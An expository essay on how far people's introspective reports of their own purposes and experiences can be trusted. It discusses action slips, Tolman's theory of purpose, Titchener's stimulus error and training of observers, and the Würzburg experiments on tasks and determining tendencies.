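# Introspective reports of one's own purposes and the stimulus error

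## What it is to report one's own purpose

People can usually say why they have just done something, and most of the time they give a purpose, such as going out to get some air or crossing the road to avoid a neighbour. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust these answers. Something the person never noticed may have set off the act. A statement of purpose can also be about several different things, and the speaker may not have settled which.

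A driver sets out for the shops on a Saturday. Her route is the same as her weekday route to the office until a junction where the shops are to the right and the office is to the left. She turns left, and her passenger asks why.

Her purpose is the end she is driving towards, which is the shops even while she is thinking about something else. The cue is whatever feature of the present situation set off the left turn. It was most likely the look of the junction, but it could have been a sensation inside her body, such as the feel of braking at that spot. The original context of the cue is the weekday drive to work, where she learned to turn left there because the turn served an end she had. The report is what she tells her passenger, which might be "I was going to the office", "I'm going to the shops", or just "Sorry, habit".

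Her mistake is a common one. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 slips, or unintended acts. He classes this sort as "capture errors", in which a more practised sequence of actions takes over from a similar one already under way. His own example is nearly the same as the driver's. He means to drive from the university to the fish store, by a route almost identical to his route home. In his theory, a skilled action is controlled by a set of schemas, or stored bodies of know-how, and each schema operates only when it is activated enough and the situation fits it. The schemas for the route home are well practised. Going to the fish store requires an extra schema, which must be active when he reaches the point where the routes part. If it is not, he drives home instead. Norman also quotes William James on absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress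 for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed.

The philosopher Amaya argues in *Out of Habit* that a slip like the driver's does not involve a change of purpose. Someone who has just moved house and finds himself driving to the old address still knows that he has moved. He is driving because he intends to go home, but habit, not belief, determines his route. His error is in performance, not in judgement. If Amaya is right, the driver's purpose did not change at the junction, even for half a minute. "I was going to the office" is then false as a report of her purpose on Saturday, though it would have been true on any of the mornings when she was learning the turn.

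### What the driver's answer could be about

The obvious way for the driver to answer is to introspect. No definition of introspection is generally agreed on, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that few philosophers of mind would drop. Introspection yields judgements about mental states or processes, and not (at least not directly) about things outside the mind. The judgements are about one's own mind. They concern what is going on in it now, or what went on a moment ago. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in the mirror has not introspected, since he could learn of anybody's anger that way. Nor can he introspect what he was thinking about on yesterday's walk, though he can introspect the memory he has of it today.

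Many philosophers would also require introspection to be direct, to take a special effort of reflection, and to detect a state that was already there. All three requirements are disputed, and detection matters most for reports of purpose. Suppose the driver, on hearing the question, decides to call at the office after all. "I'm going to the office" is now true, and she knows it in a way her passenger does not. But she made it true by deciding, and she has learned nothing about why she turned. A working definition can leave these disputes open and define introspection as judging one's own current or very recent mental states in a way that is not open to other people. The limit to very recent states excludes many reports. If the passenger waits until dinner to ask, the driver has to rely on memory, and quite possibly she will reconstruct her purpose.

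Even at the junction, her answer could be about her experience around the time of the turn, such as a mental picture of the bakery, a worry about a phone call, or how the junction looked as she approached. Experience is harder to describe than it sounds, because people slide into describing the junction itself, a mistake that early introspective psychologists called the stimulus error. Her answer could also be a claim about what caused the turn, for instance that the sight of the junction set off a practised movement. Psychologists dispute whether people can report such processes or only guess at them. Or she could be giving a reason, meaning a consideration in favour of turning left, such as that the road on the right floods. That would be a good reason whether or not it moved her, and people who state their reasons may not mean to describe causes at all.

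She can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. She may well have been picturing the bakery but have no idea what made her turn the wheel. She may also give an excellent reason that occurred to her only when the passenger asked.

A report of purpose does not fit neatly under any of the three. The purpose need not have been part of the content of her experience, since she was on her way to the shops the whole time she was worrying about the phone call. It usually comes with a reason (she is out of bread and the shops have some). Listeners also take the report to explain, at least partly, why the act happened, so it includes some claim about process.

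### Ascribing a purpose without asking

If the driver can have a purpose while her mind is elsewhere, something other than her present thoughts must make it her purpose. The American psychologist Edward Tolman tried to say what that is in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920). He wanted to know how purpose works and left aside how it feels, so his account does not rely on anything the agent reports.

Tolman begins with a slot machine, where a penny goes in (the stimulus) and a piece of candy comes out (the response). People are not that simple, because the same stimulus can produce different responses on different days. A man may cry over a book one day and laugh at it the next. Learning accounts for some of the variation. Tolman attributes the rest to the organism's internal state at the moment, which he calls a determining adjustment.

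A determining adjustment readies a person for a whole class of acts, which Tolman calls subordinate acts. Anger, for example, readies a person to do one group of things to an object, and curiosity another. Particular stimuli, not the adjustment, determine which act in the class happens next. The acts therefore vary, sometimes wildly, while the class stays the same, which is why Tolman supposes that there is an adjustment over and above the movements. Adjustments can also be nested. A man's leg movements come under a walking adjustment, the walking under anger at a business opponent he is on his way to confront, and the anger under his business concerns.

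The acts continue until one of them produces a new situation, and the response to that situation removes the condition that aroused the adjustment. The adjustment then ends too. Tolman thinks this is enough to justify talk of purpose. The adjustment provides the purpose, the subordinate acts are the means, and the purpose is fulfilled when one of those acts removes the adjustment.

Tolman's main illustration is an experiment by Edward Thorndike, who shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. For eight or ten minutes, the kitten continuously tried to squeeze through every opening, bit the bars and clawed at anything loose. Usually one of its strokes happened to catch a wire loop or lift a latch, the door opened, and the kitten went out and ate. Tolman's interpretation is that hunger arouses a food-getting adjustment, which makes the kitten ready to squeeze, bite and claw. Each of those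 acts then has its own trigger, often some part of the cage. A movement brings the kitten up against a new feature, and its response to that feature brings it up against another. Eating ends the hunger and, with it, the food-getting adjustment.

In this account, a purpose and a cue can both explain the same act. The kitten clawed at the loop because the loop was in front of it, and it did so to get food. The purpose explains why the loop set off clawing at all, when a well-fed kitten might have ignored it. Most of what the driver does on her way to the shops can be explained in the same two ways. Her left turn is the exception, because there the cue set off an act that did not serve her purpose.

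Tolman notes that the kitten's activity can stop without its purpose being fulfilled. The kitten may be so frightened by its bumps and bruises that it runs off and hides when the door opens, or it may struggle until it is too exhausted to go on. In both cases the purpose is unfulfilled because no act that the adjustment released has removed the hunger.

Tolman extends the account to people with the case of a man trapped in a burning hotel. The man may rush at every exit, as the kitten would, or he may stop and try the exits in thought, going from door to corridor to stairs until he reaches the image of open road and then moves. Tolman treats such thoughts as internal stand-ins for the stimuli the man would meet if he acted, and he still does not rely on anything the man reports.

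Tolman credits most of this to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, but disagrees with him about the role of learning. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry tries to distinguish acting for the sake of a result from merely bringing it about. A thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature, but the furnace comes on because the temperature fell, according to a fixed rule. The steady temperature is a constant outcome of that rule and doesn't explain why the furnace came on, though Perry thinks it would not be nonsense to call that temperature good from the heating plant's point of view. He reserves "purpose" for cases where the response occurs only because it has a certain result, and he expects to find these among adjustments that experience can modify. On Tolman's account of this view, the kitten's behavior is purposive because over repeated trials it keeps the successful act and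 drops the others. Tolman thinks it is enough that the kitten hits about on every trial until it gets out. Even if it never got any faster, he would still say that it hits about in order to get out.

Tolman's criterion is the more useful of the two in the driver's case because it applies to a single trip. Someone who drives once to a town she will never visit again surely has a purpose in going, even though there is no series of trials. But the criterion is rather easy to meet. A heating system that switched on one radiator after another at random until the room warmed up would seem to pass. Tolman later proposed a stricter criterion. An Indiana University dissertation, *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), credits him and the philosopher Stephen Pepper with a definition that combines the two ideas: the agent varies its responses until one reaches the goal, and on later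 occasions it tends to leave out the ones that failed.

The dissertation tests that definition against seven objections, one of which forces a major change. If two outcomes always come together as a matter of law, an agent that persists until it gets one also persists until it gets the other, even if only one is its goal. Thorndike's kitten shows a milder form of the problem. Tolman says the kitten is after food, and then says it hits about for the sake of getting out. Thorndike's own impression was that it paid little attention to the food and just wanted to escape. Opening the door gave the kitten both food and escape, so its struggles in that cage don't show which it wanted, though its behavior in a cage with the food inside might.

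Other philosophers thought that no pattern of behaviour could be sufficient for purpose. Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, gives the example of a water tank with a ball float, which restores its own level whenever someone draws water but does not act purposively. For Ducasse, an act is purposive only if the agent believes that it will bring something about, wants that thing, and acts because of the belief and the desire together. A prospector digging for gold meets this condition, but a squirrel storing nuts does not, since nobody supposes the squirrel believes that the nuts will save it from starving next winter. Ducasse allows the belief and the desire to be described in terms of either consciousness or nerve currents, as long as they exist and cause the act. By this test the driver's trip is purposive but her left turn is not, because her desire to reach the shops and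 her belief that they were to the right did not cause her to turn left.

### When a report of purpose is accurate

A report of purpose is accurate if it names the end that the agent's activity was serving at the time. For Tolman, that is the end that would have stopped the activity once the agent reached it. For Ducasse, it is what the agent wanted and acted to get, given her beliefs about how to get it. The report need not mention the cue, and the agent need not have been thinking of the end when she acted. If a driver on her way to the shops takes the turn for the office, "I'm going to the shops" is accurate about the trip but doesn't explain the turn. "I was going to the office" is false, but it fits the turn so well that both the passenger and the driver may believe it.

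The best evidence against her report that she was heading to the office is what she does next. If the report were true, she would look for another route if she found the road closed, and she would park when she reached the office. If she instead groans at the sight of the gates and turns back, her report is doubtful.

Evidence about the cue comes instead from changing the situation and seeing whether the act changes. Tolman (1922) describes the method in animals. If a mouse can learn to behave differently towards blue and yellow, but not towards red and green, it can use the first difference to guide its behaviour but not the second. With drivers, one could hide the familiar corner behind scaffolding and count how many still turned left. If far fewer did, and those who had turned at the uncovered corner sincerely denied that its appearance had influenced them, many of them would be wrong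 about the cue, though they could still be right about where they were going.

We can't run such an experiment on a single past act, and the evidence against a report of its purpose tends to include other reports. Norman needed to know what people had intended before he could call an action a slip, so he analysed records that the person or an observer had made straight after the event, with as much as possible about what the person had been thinking. Amaya discusses the case of Johannes Mehserle, a police officer who shot Oscar Grant dead on a railway platform in Oakland on 1 January 2009 and said that he had meant to draw his taser. The prosecution replied that the two weapons felt different in the hand, and that he wore them on opposite sides of his body, so drawing one took quite different movements from drawing the other. The defence pointed to his many hours of practice with the gun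 and very few with the taser, his warning that he was about to use the taser, and the way he put his hands to his head afterwards.

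## The stimulus error in introspective psychology

If the passenger asks the driver to describe what she experienced at the junction, she will probably say that she saw the turning for the office. Her answer describes a road and where it goes, but leaves out how the road looked from her seat, the pressure of the brake pedal under her foot, and the word "left", if it ran through her head. Edward Titchener, who directed the psychology laboratory at Cornell University and insisted more than anyone on training people to introspect, thought that nearly everybody answers such questions this way.

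Titchener (1905), in *Experimental Psychology*, his manual for laboratory students, wrote that people are "constantly confusing sensations with their stimuli, with their objects, with their meanings". A stimulus is the physical process that acts on a sense organ, such as a vibration of the air. The object might be a violin, and the meaning might be that the violin is flat and needs tuning. Titchener points out that people ordinarily say one pair of gloves is lighter than another, not that one visual sensation is lighter than another. They say that a box is heavy, and don't mention the intensity of the sensations in their skin and muscles.

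By 1912 this confusion was called the stimulus error. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) says that an observer (his word for the subject of an experiment) commits it when he exchanges the attitude of descriptive psychology for that of common sense or natural science. Typically he attends to the stimulus when he should be attending to the sensation. Whether he has made a mistake therefore depends on what the experimenter asked him to do. Titchener imagines a geologist, a farmer, a landscape gardener and a psychologist who cross the same country and report on it. All four reports may be true, but only the psychologist set out to describe the experience. Similarly, a driver who talks about the road has made no stimulus error if her passenger only asked why she turned. The error can also be harmless. Titchener thought it made little difference whether people matching colours believed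 they were matching sensations or pieces of coloured paper.

The stimulus error does a great deal of harm in psychophysics, the study of how experience depends on physical stimuli. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in 1860, treated each sensation as a sum of equal parts, like inches on a yardstick. Titchener replied that only stimuli are made up this way. In his example, five lamps behind a ground-glass globe light one room, and two lamps behind a similar globe light another. Anyone can see that the first room is brighter, but not how many times brighter. Taking off the globes and counting the lamps doesn't help, because the ratio of 5 to 2 describes the lamps, not the sensations. An observer who counted them and then reported that the first room looked two and a half times as bright would be committing the stimulus error.

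An analogy that Titchener took from the Belgian psychologist Delboeuf shows the damage. An electric current *a* in a coil of wire deflects a magnetic needle by an angle θ, where *a* = *k* tan θ and *k* is a constant. Equal additions to the current move the needle less and less, and it never reaches 90°. Brightness behaves similarly. The first candle makes a dark room much brighter, while a later one makes hardly any difference. If an assistant who is meant to read the angle looks at the ammeter instead and writes down figures proportional to the current, his figures will form a straight line and hide the law that the experiment was designed to find.

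In *Stimulus Error and the Red Herring of Introspection*, Feest points out that Titchener's term covers two mistakes, one by the subject and one by the experimenter. The subject mistakes a description of the object for a description of the experience. The experimenter trusts the subject's report and so builds a measurement error into the results. Feest explains that the problem is hard to avoid because psychophysicists need separate measures of the stimulus and the experience, but can only access the experience by presenting the stimulus. The subject's description of one may therefore contaminate the description of the other.

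Some psychologists doubted that observers could be describing sensations. Fullerton and Cattell, in *The Psychophysics of Movement*, had concluded that people who estimate differences between movements tend to judge the movements themselves, "in their objective relations". The estimates did not follow the logarithm of the stimulus, as they would have if people were reporting sensations that obeyed Fechner's law. In Fullerton and Cattell's view, the errors people made were physical quantities, and nobody had directly measured a mental one. If they were right, what Titchener called an error is what people do when they estimate, and the experimenter is mistaken to call it one.

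### Rods, weights and points on the skin

Titchener's student Edwin Boring identified several uses of the term "stimulus error" in a 1921 article. According to Hatfield's *The Stimulus Error and Experimental Design*, the term primarily means that subjects in an experiment on sensation answer based on their beliefs about the physical stimulus when they should report how things appear to them. One of Boring's cases comes from the German psychologist Götz Martius, who in 1889 had people judge the sizes of rods at various distances. Martius had to direct them to the apparent sizes because people normally attend to the real ones.

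Most people shown one metre rod close by and another at the far end of a hall would say that the two are the same length, and they would be right about the rods. But the experimenter may want to know how long the far rod looks. An observer who says "the same" because he assumes that the experimenter bought a matching pair has answered the wrong question. Since people see the sizes of distant things fairly well, the far rod may also *look* the same length, and an observer who accurately reports its appearance would then give the same answer.

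The two kinds of answer are easier to distinguish with weights. In Titchener's manual, the experimenter asks whether one weight is heavier than another, lighter, or equal, and "heavier" can refer either to the weight or to the feeling of lifting it. If someone lifts a small tin and a large box that weigh the same, the tin will usually feel heavier, even after she has weighed both. If it does, and she answers "equal" when asked how the lifting felt, she is reporting what she knows about the weights instead of what she felt, though the same answer would be correct if the experimenter had asked about the weights themselves.

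In the two-point experiment, an experimenter touches the skin with two points and finds how far apart they must be for the person to notice that there are two. On the older conception of Weber and Fechner, which Tawney disputes in *The Perception of Two Points Not the Space-Threshold*, the threshold for a patch of skin is the distance at which someone first perceives the points as two. Suppose that at some smaller distance the touch feels like a single blunt, stretched-out spot. A clever observer learns that one point never feels like that, so he says "two". He is right about the number of points, but he felt only one spot. His measured threshold will be lower than that of an equally sensitive observer who waits until he feels two. The lower threshold partly reflects his skill at guessing, even if the experimenter publishes it as a fact about touch.

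### What could show a report to be wrong

If reports of experience can go wrong in this way, an experimenter needs to catch the mistakes, and the obvious method is to compare the report with the stimulus. Critics of introspection did this at a meeting of experimental psychologists, using experiments with the tachistoscope, a device that shows letters or figures for a fraction of a second. Observers reported seeing things that were not there, missed much of what was there, and misdescribed some of the rest. The critics concluded that introspection is wholly unreliable.

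Titchener answered that the critics had committed the stimulus error themselves. The observer's task was to describe the experience that the brief exposure produced. His report might be "fantastically wrong" about the letters and still "absolutely accurate" about the experience.

This is a good reply. If a word on the card is misprinted and the observer reports it correctly spelled, he may really have had the experience of seeing it spelled correctly. The experimenter could then learn something about his experience from his mistake about the card. But Titchener has ruled out the easiest check on such reports, and he still needs one. He agrees that an observer's description may be mistaken or incomplete, and says that psychologists must use every possible means to find the mistakes. Workers in his laboratory had come to regard questioning the observer as dangerous, and he thought it better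 to clear up a doubtful point by changing the set-up or the material. He gives no general rule, however, for deciding when a report of experience is false.

Three kinds of evidence might replace a comparison with the stimulus: predictions from physiology about what a person should experience, agreement among several observers, and consistency between a report and the observer's other behaviour, such as the mistakes he makes in adjusting a figure. Titchener's programme for training observers gives some idea of how much each can establish.

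### Training observers

Titchener thought that untrained people are the worst judges of their own experience. They let their attention wander, lack words for what they notice, and start to form theories after a few trials. Even naive observers, he thought, have already absorbed a psychology from ordinary language and tradition. His remedy for these problems was practice. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first formal psychology laboratory, reportedly would not accept data from anyone who had performed fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections. *Titchener's Introspective Training Manual* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) repeats that story and works through several exercises from Titchener's 1,600-page course.

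One exercise uses difference tones. When two tones sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a third, lower tone whose frequency is the difference between the other two frequencies. On the standard view, this tone comes from distortion in the ear and is not present in the air. Titchener started his students on whistles of about 1,584 and 1,980 hertz, which should produce a tone of 396 hertz, two octaves below the lower whistle. He then used 1,584 and 2,376 hertz, which give a loud difference tone at 792, before moving on to quieter and shorter tones. To check the students' reports, he suggested sounding several ordinary tones and asking which was closest in pitch to the one they said they heard.

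The check works because acoustics and the physiology of the ear predict the pitch. So Titchener did, in a sense, use the stimulus to judge the report, but only with a theory of how the ear would change that stimulus. Nobody has such a theory for most experiences, and certainly not for what goes through a driver's mind at a junction.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that the students were introspecting. Trying to hear a difference tone seems to him just like trying to hear a faint sound in the room. He thinks the exercise counts as introspective training anyway, because a student who has learned to pick out these tones can describe what she hears more fully. Other combinations of the two frequencies sometimes produce further tones, and he thinks Titchener never sufficiently considered the trained observer who denies hearing one that her colleagues report. The tone may be missing from her experience,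 or it may be there and she has failed to notice it. Titchener usually wrote that such an observer did not "hear" the tone, which could mean either.

Titchener had no such prediction for afterimages, so he relied on agreement between reports. His student sat in a dark room for five minutes, stared at the vertical bar of a bright window for 20 seconds, then closed his eyes and reported the colours he saw over the next few minutes. He was to repeat this until he reported much the same thing on every trial. Beginners gave a "mere chaos" of descriptions. Titchener wrote that with practice they came to agree on the essentials: sky blue, then green, yellow (for some of them), deep red, deep blue and sometimes a dark green.

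Other laboratories did not all agree. In 1913 Paul Homuth, who required several months of practice, reported that the centre of the image was mostly blue alternating with violets and magenta, and ended brownish-yellow. In 1922 William Berry reviewed the literature as far back as Aristotle and concluded that there is no consistent sequence of colours. Robertson and Fry objected in 1937 that earlier researchers had worked under very different conditions. Their own observers agreed with one another and more or less with Titchener. Psychologists then dropped the question without settling it.

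Schwitzgebel tried a version of the exercise in 2009 and saw white, lavender, brilliant red and finally a blackish blue, but no green. He can't bring himself to believe that he missed it, though he wonders whether he is showing the same unjustified confidence that he criticises in others. His result is hard to reconcile with Titchener's view that the sequence comes from features of the retina that everyone has. If the retina produces the colours, practice at describing them should not change them. The beginners may have overlooked a vivid green, or the practised observers may have learned what to report. Practice may also have helped them keep their eyes still, which could have changed the afterimage. Agreement among people who trained in the same laboratory, and were told to repeat the exercise until their reports matched, can't show which explanation is right.

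Schwitzgebel's last exercise concerns weak visual illusions, where behaviour might provide a check on introspective reports. Titchener showed his students a plain cross with two lines of equal length. Schwitzgebel finds that most people report no illusion at first, but experts say that the vertical line looks longer to normal observers. An experimenter could let people adjust the lines until they seem equal, and see whether they consistently make the vertical one too short. But people would be judging the lines, so a test meant to catch errors in reports of experience would again collect reports of the stimulus. Someone who knows about the illusion may correct for it, and someone who doesn't may make a consistent error even if neither line looked longer in the original figure.

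Schwitzgebel describes a result that would be persuasive. Suppose one observer reports small illusions in several figures where most people report none. Everyone then takes the adjustment test, and everyone errs slightly in the directions she described. It would be reasonable to think that they all had the illusions and that she was better at noticing them. As far as he knows, nobody ever gave Titchener's trainees, or anyone else, a test like this. He concludes that psychologists abandoned classical training without adequately testing its effects. He thinks it might be worth trying again, and he would bet on mixed results.

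Evidence from Titchener's own laboratory suggests that practice did not eliminate the tendency to describe meanings. Titchener found it in everyone, though it was strongest in beginners. Practised observers often described the parts of an experience they had marked for report and summed up the rest by what it meant. Some began with the meaning and used it to guide their recall. Occasionally, an observer who could not remember part of an experience used its meaning to imagine what it must have been like. If trained observers did this a moment after an experiment, the driver may well do it too. She could remember that she was on her way to the shops, imagine a picture of the bakery, and sincerely report the picture as a memory.

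### Disputes over what there is to describe

Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that psychologists never stopped using introspection, and that the common textbook history, in which psychology began with introspection but replaced it with the study of behaviour because it was unreliable, is largely a myth. Feest thinks that the main dispute with Titchener was about his structuralism, the programme of analysing experience into its elements, rather than about introspection.

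The Gestalt psychologists, who held that people ordinarily experience whole forms and not collections of separate sensations, turned Titchener's charge of stimulus error against him. They accused psychologists like him of assuming that each element of the stimulus produces a matching element of experience, which they called the mosaic hypothesis. Titchener believed that the elementary sensations of sight have only two dimensions, like the image on the retina, and that people learn to see depth. A Gestalt psychologist would say that an observer who looks at a room and reports flat patches of colour has described something much closer to the retinal image than to his experience of a room. Titchener would have said that an observer who reports a room is describing the stimulus.

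Better training could not settle the dispute between Titchener and the Gestalt psychologists. A single note on a violin contains upper partials, fainter tones at higher frequencies, and a practised listener can learn to pick one out. Hatfield explains that, for Titchener, she has noticed something that was in her experience of the note all along. The Gestalt psychologists thought that by listening this way she had replaced her normal experience with a new one. Both sides expect her to report the partial, so her report supports neither view over the other. Feest concludes that their actual disagreement was about which stimuli psychologists should use, isolated elements or whole configurations. Titchener's position was also less secure than his accusations suggest. According to Hatfield, he accepted that even a trained introspector never experiences a bare sensation, and that the existence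 of such elements is a matter of theory.

A more radical objection is that observers have nothing to describe except objects. The philosopher Gilbert Harman asks his reader to look at a tree and try to attend to features of the visual experience itself. He predicts that the reader will find only features of the tree, a claim philosophers call the transparency of experience. If he is right, an observer who describes the tree when asked to describe his experience has made no mistake.

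Hatfield thinks the argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. Psychologists from William James to James Gibson accepted that experience starts out as experience of a scene, and they still found ways to study aspects of it, such as how big something looks. Schwitzgebel explains the difference between introspection and perception without inner objects. In his view, they differ mainly in their goals, and so in what counts as getting it right. Someone with tinnitus who reports a ringing is mistaken if she was listening for sounds in the room, but correct if she was describing what she hears. A person can also learn about a warped window by looking at a tree through it, attending to the tree the whole time and using how it looks to find out about the glass.

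Schwitzgebel's account keeps what is useful in Titchener's idea without requiring a belief in elementary sensations. A speaker commits the stimulus error if she is supposed to describe her experience but bases her answer on facts about the object instead. The account leaves open what experience she had, and the instruction itself may affect that experience.

Hatfield examines this problem using experiments by Samuel Fernberger, Egon Brunswik, Boring and others, in which people gave different answers about size and shape when the instructions changed. He distinguishes three explanations, which are easiest to see with the rods. One is that the observer has both a visual experience and a concept of what he is looking at. The far rod looks shorter to him, but he takes it to be a metre long, and the instruction determines which of these he reports. This explanation is the closest to Titchener's,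 and it implies that an observer who answers "the same" when asked about appearance commits a stimulus error.

Both answers may instead describe a single experience, in which the far rod looks like a metre rod and also looks as if it takes up less of the view. On this reading, the instruction specifies which aspect to report, and an observer who reports the wrong one has still said something true about how the rods look.

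The remaining explanation is that the task changes the experience. A man trying to judge the rods' real sizes would then see them differently from a man trying to compare their appearances. If a man misunderstands the instruction and says that the rods look the same, he may be accurately describing the experience his misunderstanding produced.

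## Tasks that guide thought without being noticed

The instruction to judge the real lengths of the rods is what psychologists at the University of Würzburg called a task (*Aufgabe*), an instruction or problem that a person has accepted and that directs what comes to mind. In the early 1900s they found that a task can keep directing someone's thoughts after he has stopped thinking about it. The same seems to be true of the driver's purpose while she worries about her phone call. But in the laboratory the experimenter knows the task because he set it, whereas nobody set the driver a task.

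The standard theory of thinking at the time was associationism, which held that one idea brings on another because the two have occurred together before. Psychologists called the links between ideas reproductive tendencies, and the strongest link was supposed to determine which idea came next. On its own, the theory has trouble explaining simple arithmetic. Someone who sees the figures 6 and 2 will say "eight" if he is adding, "four" if he is subtracting and "three" if he is dividing, although the figures and his past experience of them are the same each time.

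### Watt's word experiments

*Thinking* (Humphrey, 1951) describes how Henry Watt studied this problem by showing people printed nouns, one at a time, and having them reply with a single word. Depending on the task, they had to name a class the thing belonged to, an example of it, a whole it was part of, one of its parts, another member of the same class, or another part of the same whole. Six people took part, but four practised observers, including Oswald Külpe, the founder of the Würzburg institute, did most of the trials. Watt ran more than 3,000 trials, timed the replies, and after each one wrote down everything the person could say about the experience.

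That is a lot to remember, so Watt divided the trial into four phases: the preparation, the appearance of the noun, any search for a reply, and the arrival of the reply. In some extra series he asked people to concentrate on a single phase.

The preparation changed quickly with practice, according to Watt's account, which Titchener (1909) translates in *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*. At the start of a series, the observer said the task to himself two or three times ("find a part") and perhaps thought of a few examples. By the second or third trial he said it once, and later not at all. He then only watched the screen, with his lips near the device that timed his voice, and felt a faint expectancy. When the noun appeared, the task sometimes came back to mind, but normally it did not.

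Often the reply followed the noun directly, without any search. On other trials a visual image came first, or a word in inner speech, or something the observer could only call a thought. Sometimes he looked for a word and failed to find it, or meant to say one word and said another. The reply could also seem to come by itself. One observer who saw "copper" reported "consciousness of the meaning of the word 'lead' spoken involuntarily". This answer was correct if his task was to name another member of the same class.

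The task affected what happened before the reply as well as the reply itself. When one observer had to name a whole, nothing came between the word and his answer on 76% of trials, and only 2% involved inner speech or an indescribable thought. When he had to name an example, those figures were 68% and 11%. Another observer had hardly any visual images when classifying things, but had them on half the trials when naming parts. Wendt (2020), in *The Problem of the Task*, illustrates the difference with the word "apple". Someone asked for a class is likely to think of "fruit", while someone asked for a whole is more likely to picture a tree.

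The replies also took longer under some tasks than others. An associationist could say that the slower tasks happened to call on weaker links. To test this, Watt assumed that the most widely shared replies were also the ones each person had made most often, and so had the strongest links. He grouped the replies by how many people had given them and compared the tasks within each group. The task still made much the same difference to speed. The check depends on that assumption, but it suggests that the task has an effect of its own. Watt concluded that thinking needs both links and a task. The links supply the possible replies, and the task makes some of them more likely to come to mind and others less. He added that a strong enough link can produce the wrong word in spite of the task, much as the driver's practised turn took her towards the office.

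### Ach and the need to say eight

Narziss Ach, who worked in the same laboratory, wanted to know how an intention formed at one moment can produce the right action later. He proposed that an accepted task leaves behind *determining tendencies*, lasting effects on later thought and action that need not be conscious. In a typical trial, a person had to lift his right index finger if he saw an E and his left if he saw an O. Ach then questioned him for several minutes about the time between the ready signal and the response.

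Some of the effects Ach reported were on perception. One person saw a pair of figures pressed together when he was adding and pressed apart when he was subtracting. Another, looking for rhymes with the letter *b* in mind, read "mek" as "bek". Ach also found that a task could produce new pairings. Someone asked to alliterate with the nonsense syllable "lep" answered "les", and from then on one syllable tended to bring back the other. The two had not occurred together before, so an old link between them can't explain the answer.

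In his most striking demonstration, Ach told a hypnotised man that he would later see two cards with two numbers on each, and that he should name the sum for the first card and the difference for the second. Ach woke him, chatted with him for a few minutes and held up the first card. The man immediately said "eight", which was the sum, and he gave the difference just as quickly for the second card. When Ach asked about the first answer, the man said, "I had the need to say eight".

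This man could report an urge but not the instruction that explained it. But August Messer, who continued Watt's experiments, found that people could recall a task after it had dropped out of consciousness. So one of Watt's observers who had stopped thinking "find a part" could presumably still have told a visitor what he was doing. The driver can also say where she is going as soon as anyone asks.

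Humphrey considers Ach's hypnotic experiment impressive evidence, and Ach used controls. Still, a hypnotised man may remember more than he admits or say what he thinks the hypnotist wants to hear.

Without hypnosis, Ach's observers often said they knew at once whether a response matched what they had set out to do. Ach called this an awareness of determination. Observers could have it without remembering the words of the instruction, and it faded with practice.

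Later work cast doubt on the idea that learned links compete with a task on their own. Ach had devised a way to measure one against the other by having people memorize pairs of syllables and then do a different task with them. *Associations do not energize behavior* recounts how Kurt Lewin used this method and repeatedly failed to find interference from the learned pairs, even after as many as 300 learning trials for a syllable. If Lewin was right, a well-practiced link may have little effect until a task makes use of it. The driver's slip would still make sense, because she was already driving somewhere by a familiar road.

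### From a missing report to a hidden cause

The Würzburg argument begins with the premise that the same stimulus produces different responses under different tasks. Watt and Ach gave good evidence for this, and anyone can check it by adding a 6 and a 2 and then subtracting the 2 from the 6.

The next premise is that people often leave the task out when they report what they were thinking as they responded, though how often depends on the experiment. In 1901, Karl Marbe had people lift two weights, turn over the one they found heavier, and describe what they had experienced. None of them mentioned a purpose. According to Titchener, Watt's explanation was that Marbe had asked only about the interval between stimulus and response, and so had missed the task, which appeared in the preparation before the stimulus. Repetition also matters. Otto Selz, who took up Watt's method a few years later,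 changed the task on every trial to keep it from fading. One of his observers, asked for something co-ordinate with "parson", took 24 seconds to reach "chaplain". Before the word came, he was aware that "something co-ordinate was very familiar", so he reported the task as well as the search. The premise is therefore true of easy tasks that people have repeated several times, but not of tasks in general.

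If nothing people report would explain the difference, it follows from these premises that something unreported steers the response. Watt wrote that the posture and faint expectancy that remained in the practised observer were common to all the tasks. A man with his lips near the voice key is in the same position whether he is about to name a part or a whole, so his position can't explain which he names.

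The claim that the steering is unconscious goes further, since people may forget what was in their minds and so fail to report it. Wilhelm Wundt, who attacked the Würzburg experiments in 1907, argued that many experiences pass too quickly to be remembered, and that an experimenter who asks about them afterwards is likely to suggest the answers. Messer had partly tested for forgetting by stopping some trials just before the noun was due and asking the observer what was in his mind. Sometimes it was the task. Other times the observer answered, "I simply thought, It's taking a long time", or said he had been attending only to the apparatus. These observers had hardly any time to forget. But because Messer interrupted them before the noun appeared, his test can't rule out that on completed trials the task came to mind briefly with the noun and was forgotten before the report.

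Alternatively, the task may have been conscious but too faint to notice. Wundt complained that the Würzburg psychologists confused what is in consciousness with what a person attends to. Humphrey compares the idea to a motorist who stares straight at a red light but isn't aware of it until a traffic officer points it out. He replies that the observers were watching for images and reported hundreds of them, so it is dogmatic to insist that they overlooked others. This is a fair answer for vivid images but a weaker one for a vague sense of what one is supposed to be doing. No experiment that relies on reports could rule out an experience too faint to report.

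A third explanation needs no hidden experience. In 1895 the physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed that the brain can be *set*, or adjusted, in advance. He described two kinds of set. A connective set determines what follows from what, as when a musician reads a score in a particular key. The key signature determines whether a printed note sends his finger to F or F sharp, though he does not think about the signature at each note. A dispositional set is involved in understanding abstract words such as "red" or "triangle". Titchener agreed with the main features of this theory and thought it explained Watt's and Ach's results very well. He gave the example of a dinner guest who changes language as he turns from one neighbour to the other, perhaps with nothing in his mind to mark the change.

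Von Kries and Titchener thus accept that something unreported steers the response, but they describe it as a brain state rather than a thought or wish outside awareness. Humphrey makes a related criticism of Ach. Ach's experiments show that a purpose can affect what people do after it has left their minds. Humphrey thinks that attributing this effect to determining tendencies is like saying that salt melts ice because it has the property of melting ice. He also complains that Ach's questions varied from person to person, and that Ach hardly mentions determining tendencies in the 150 pages describing his original experiments.

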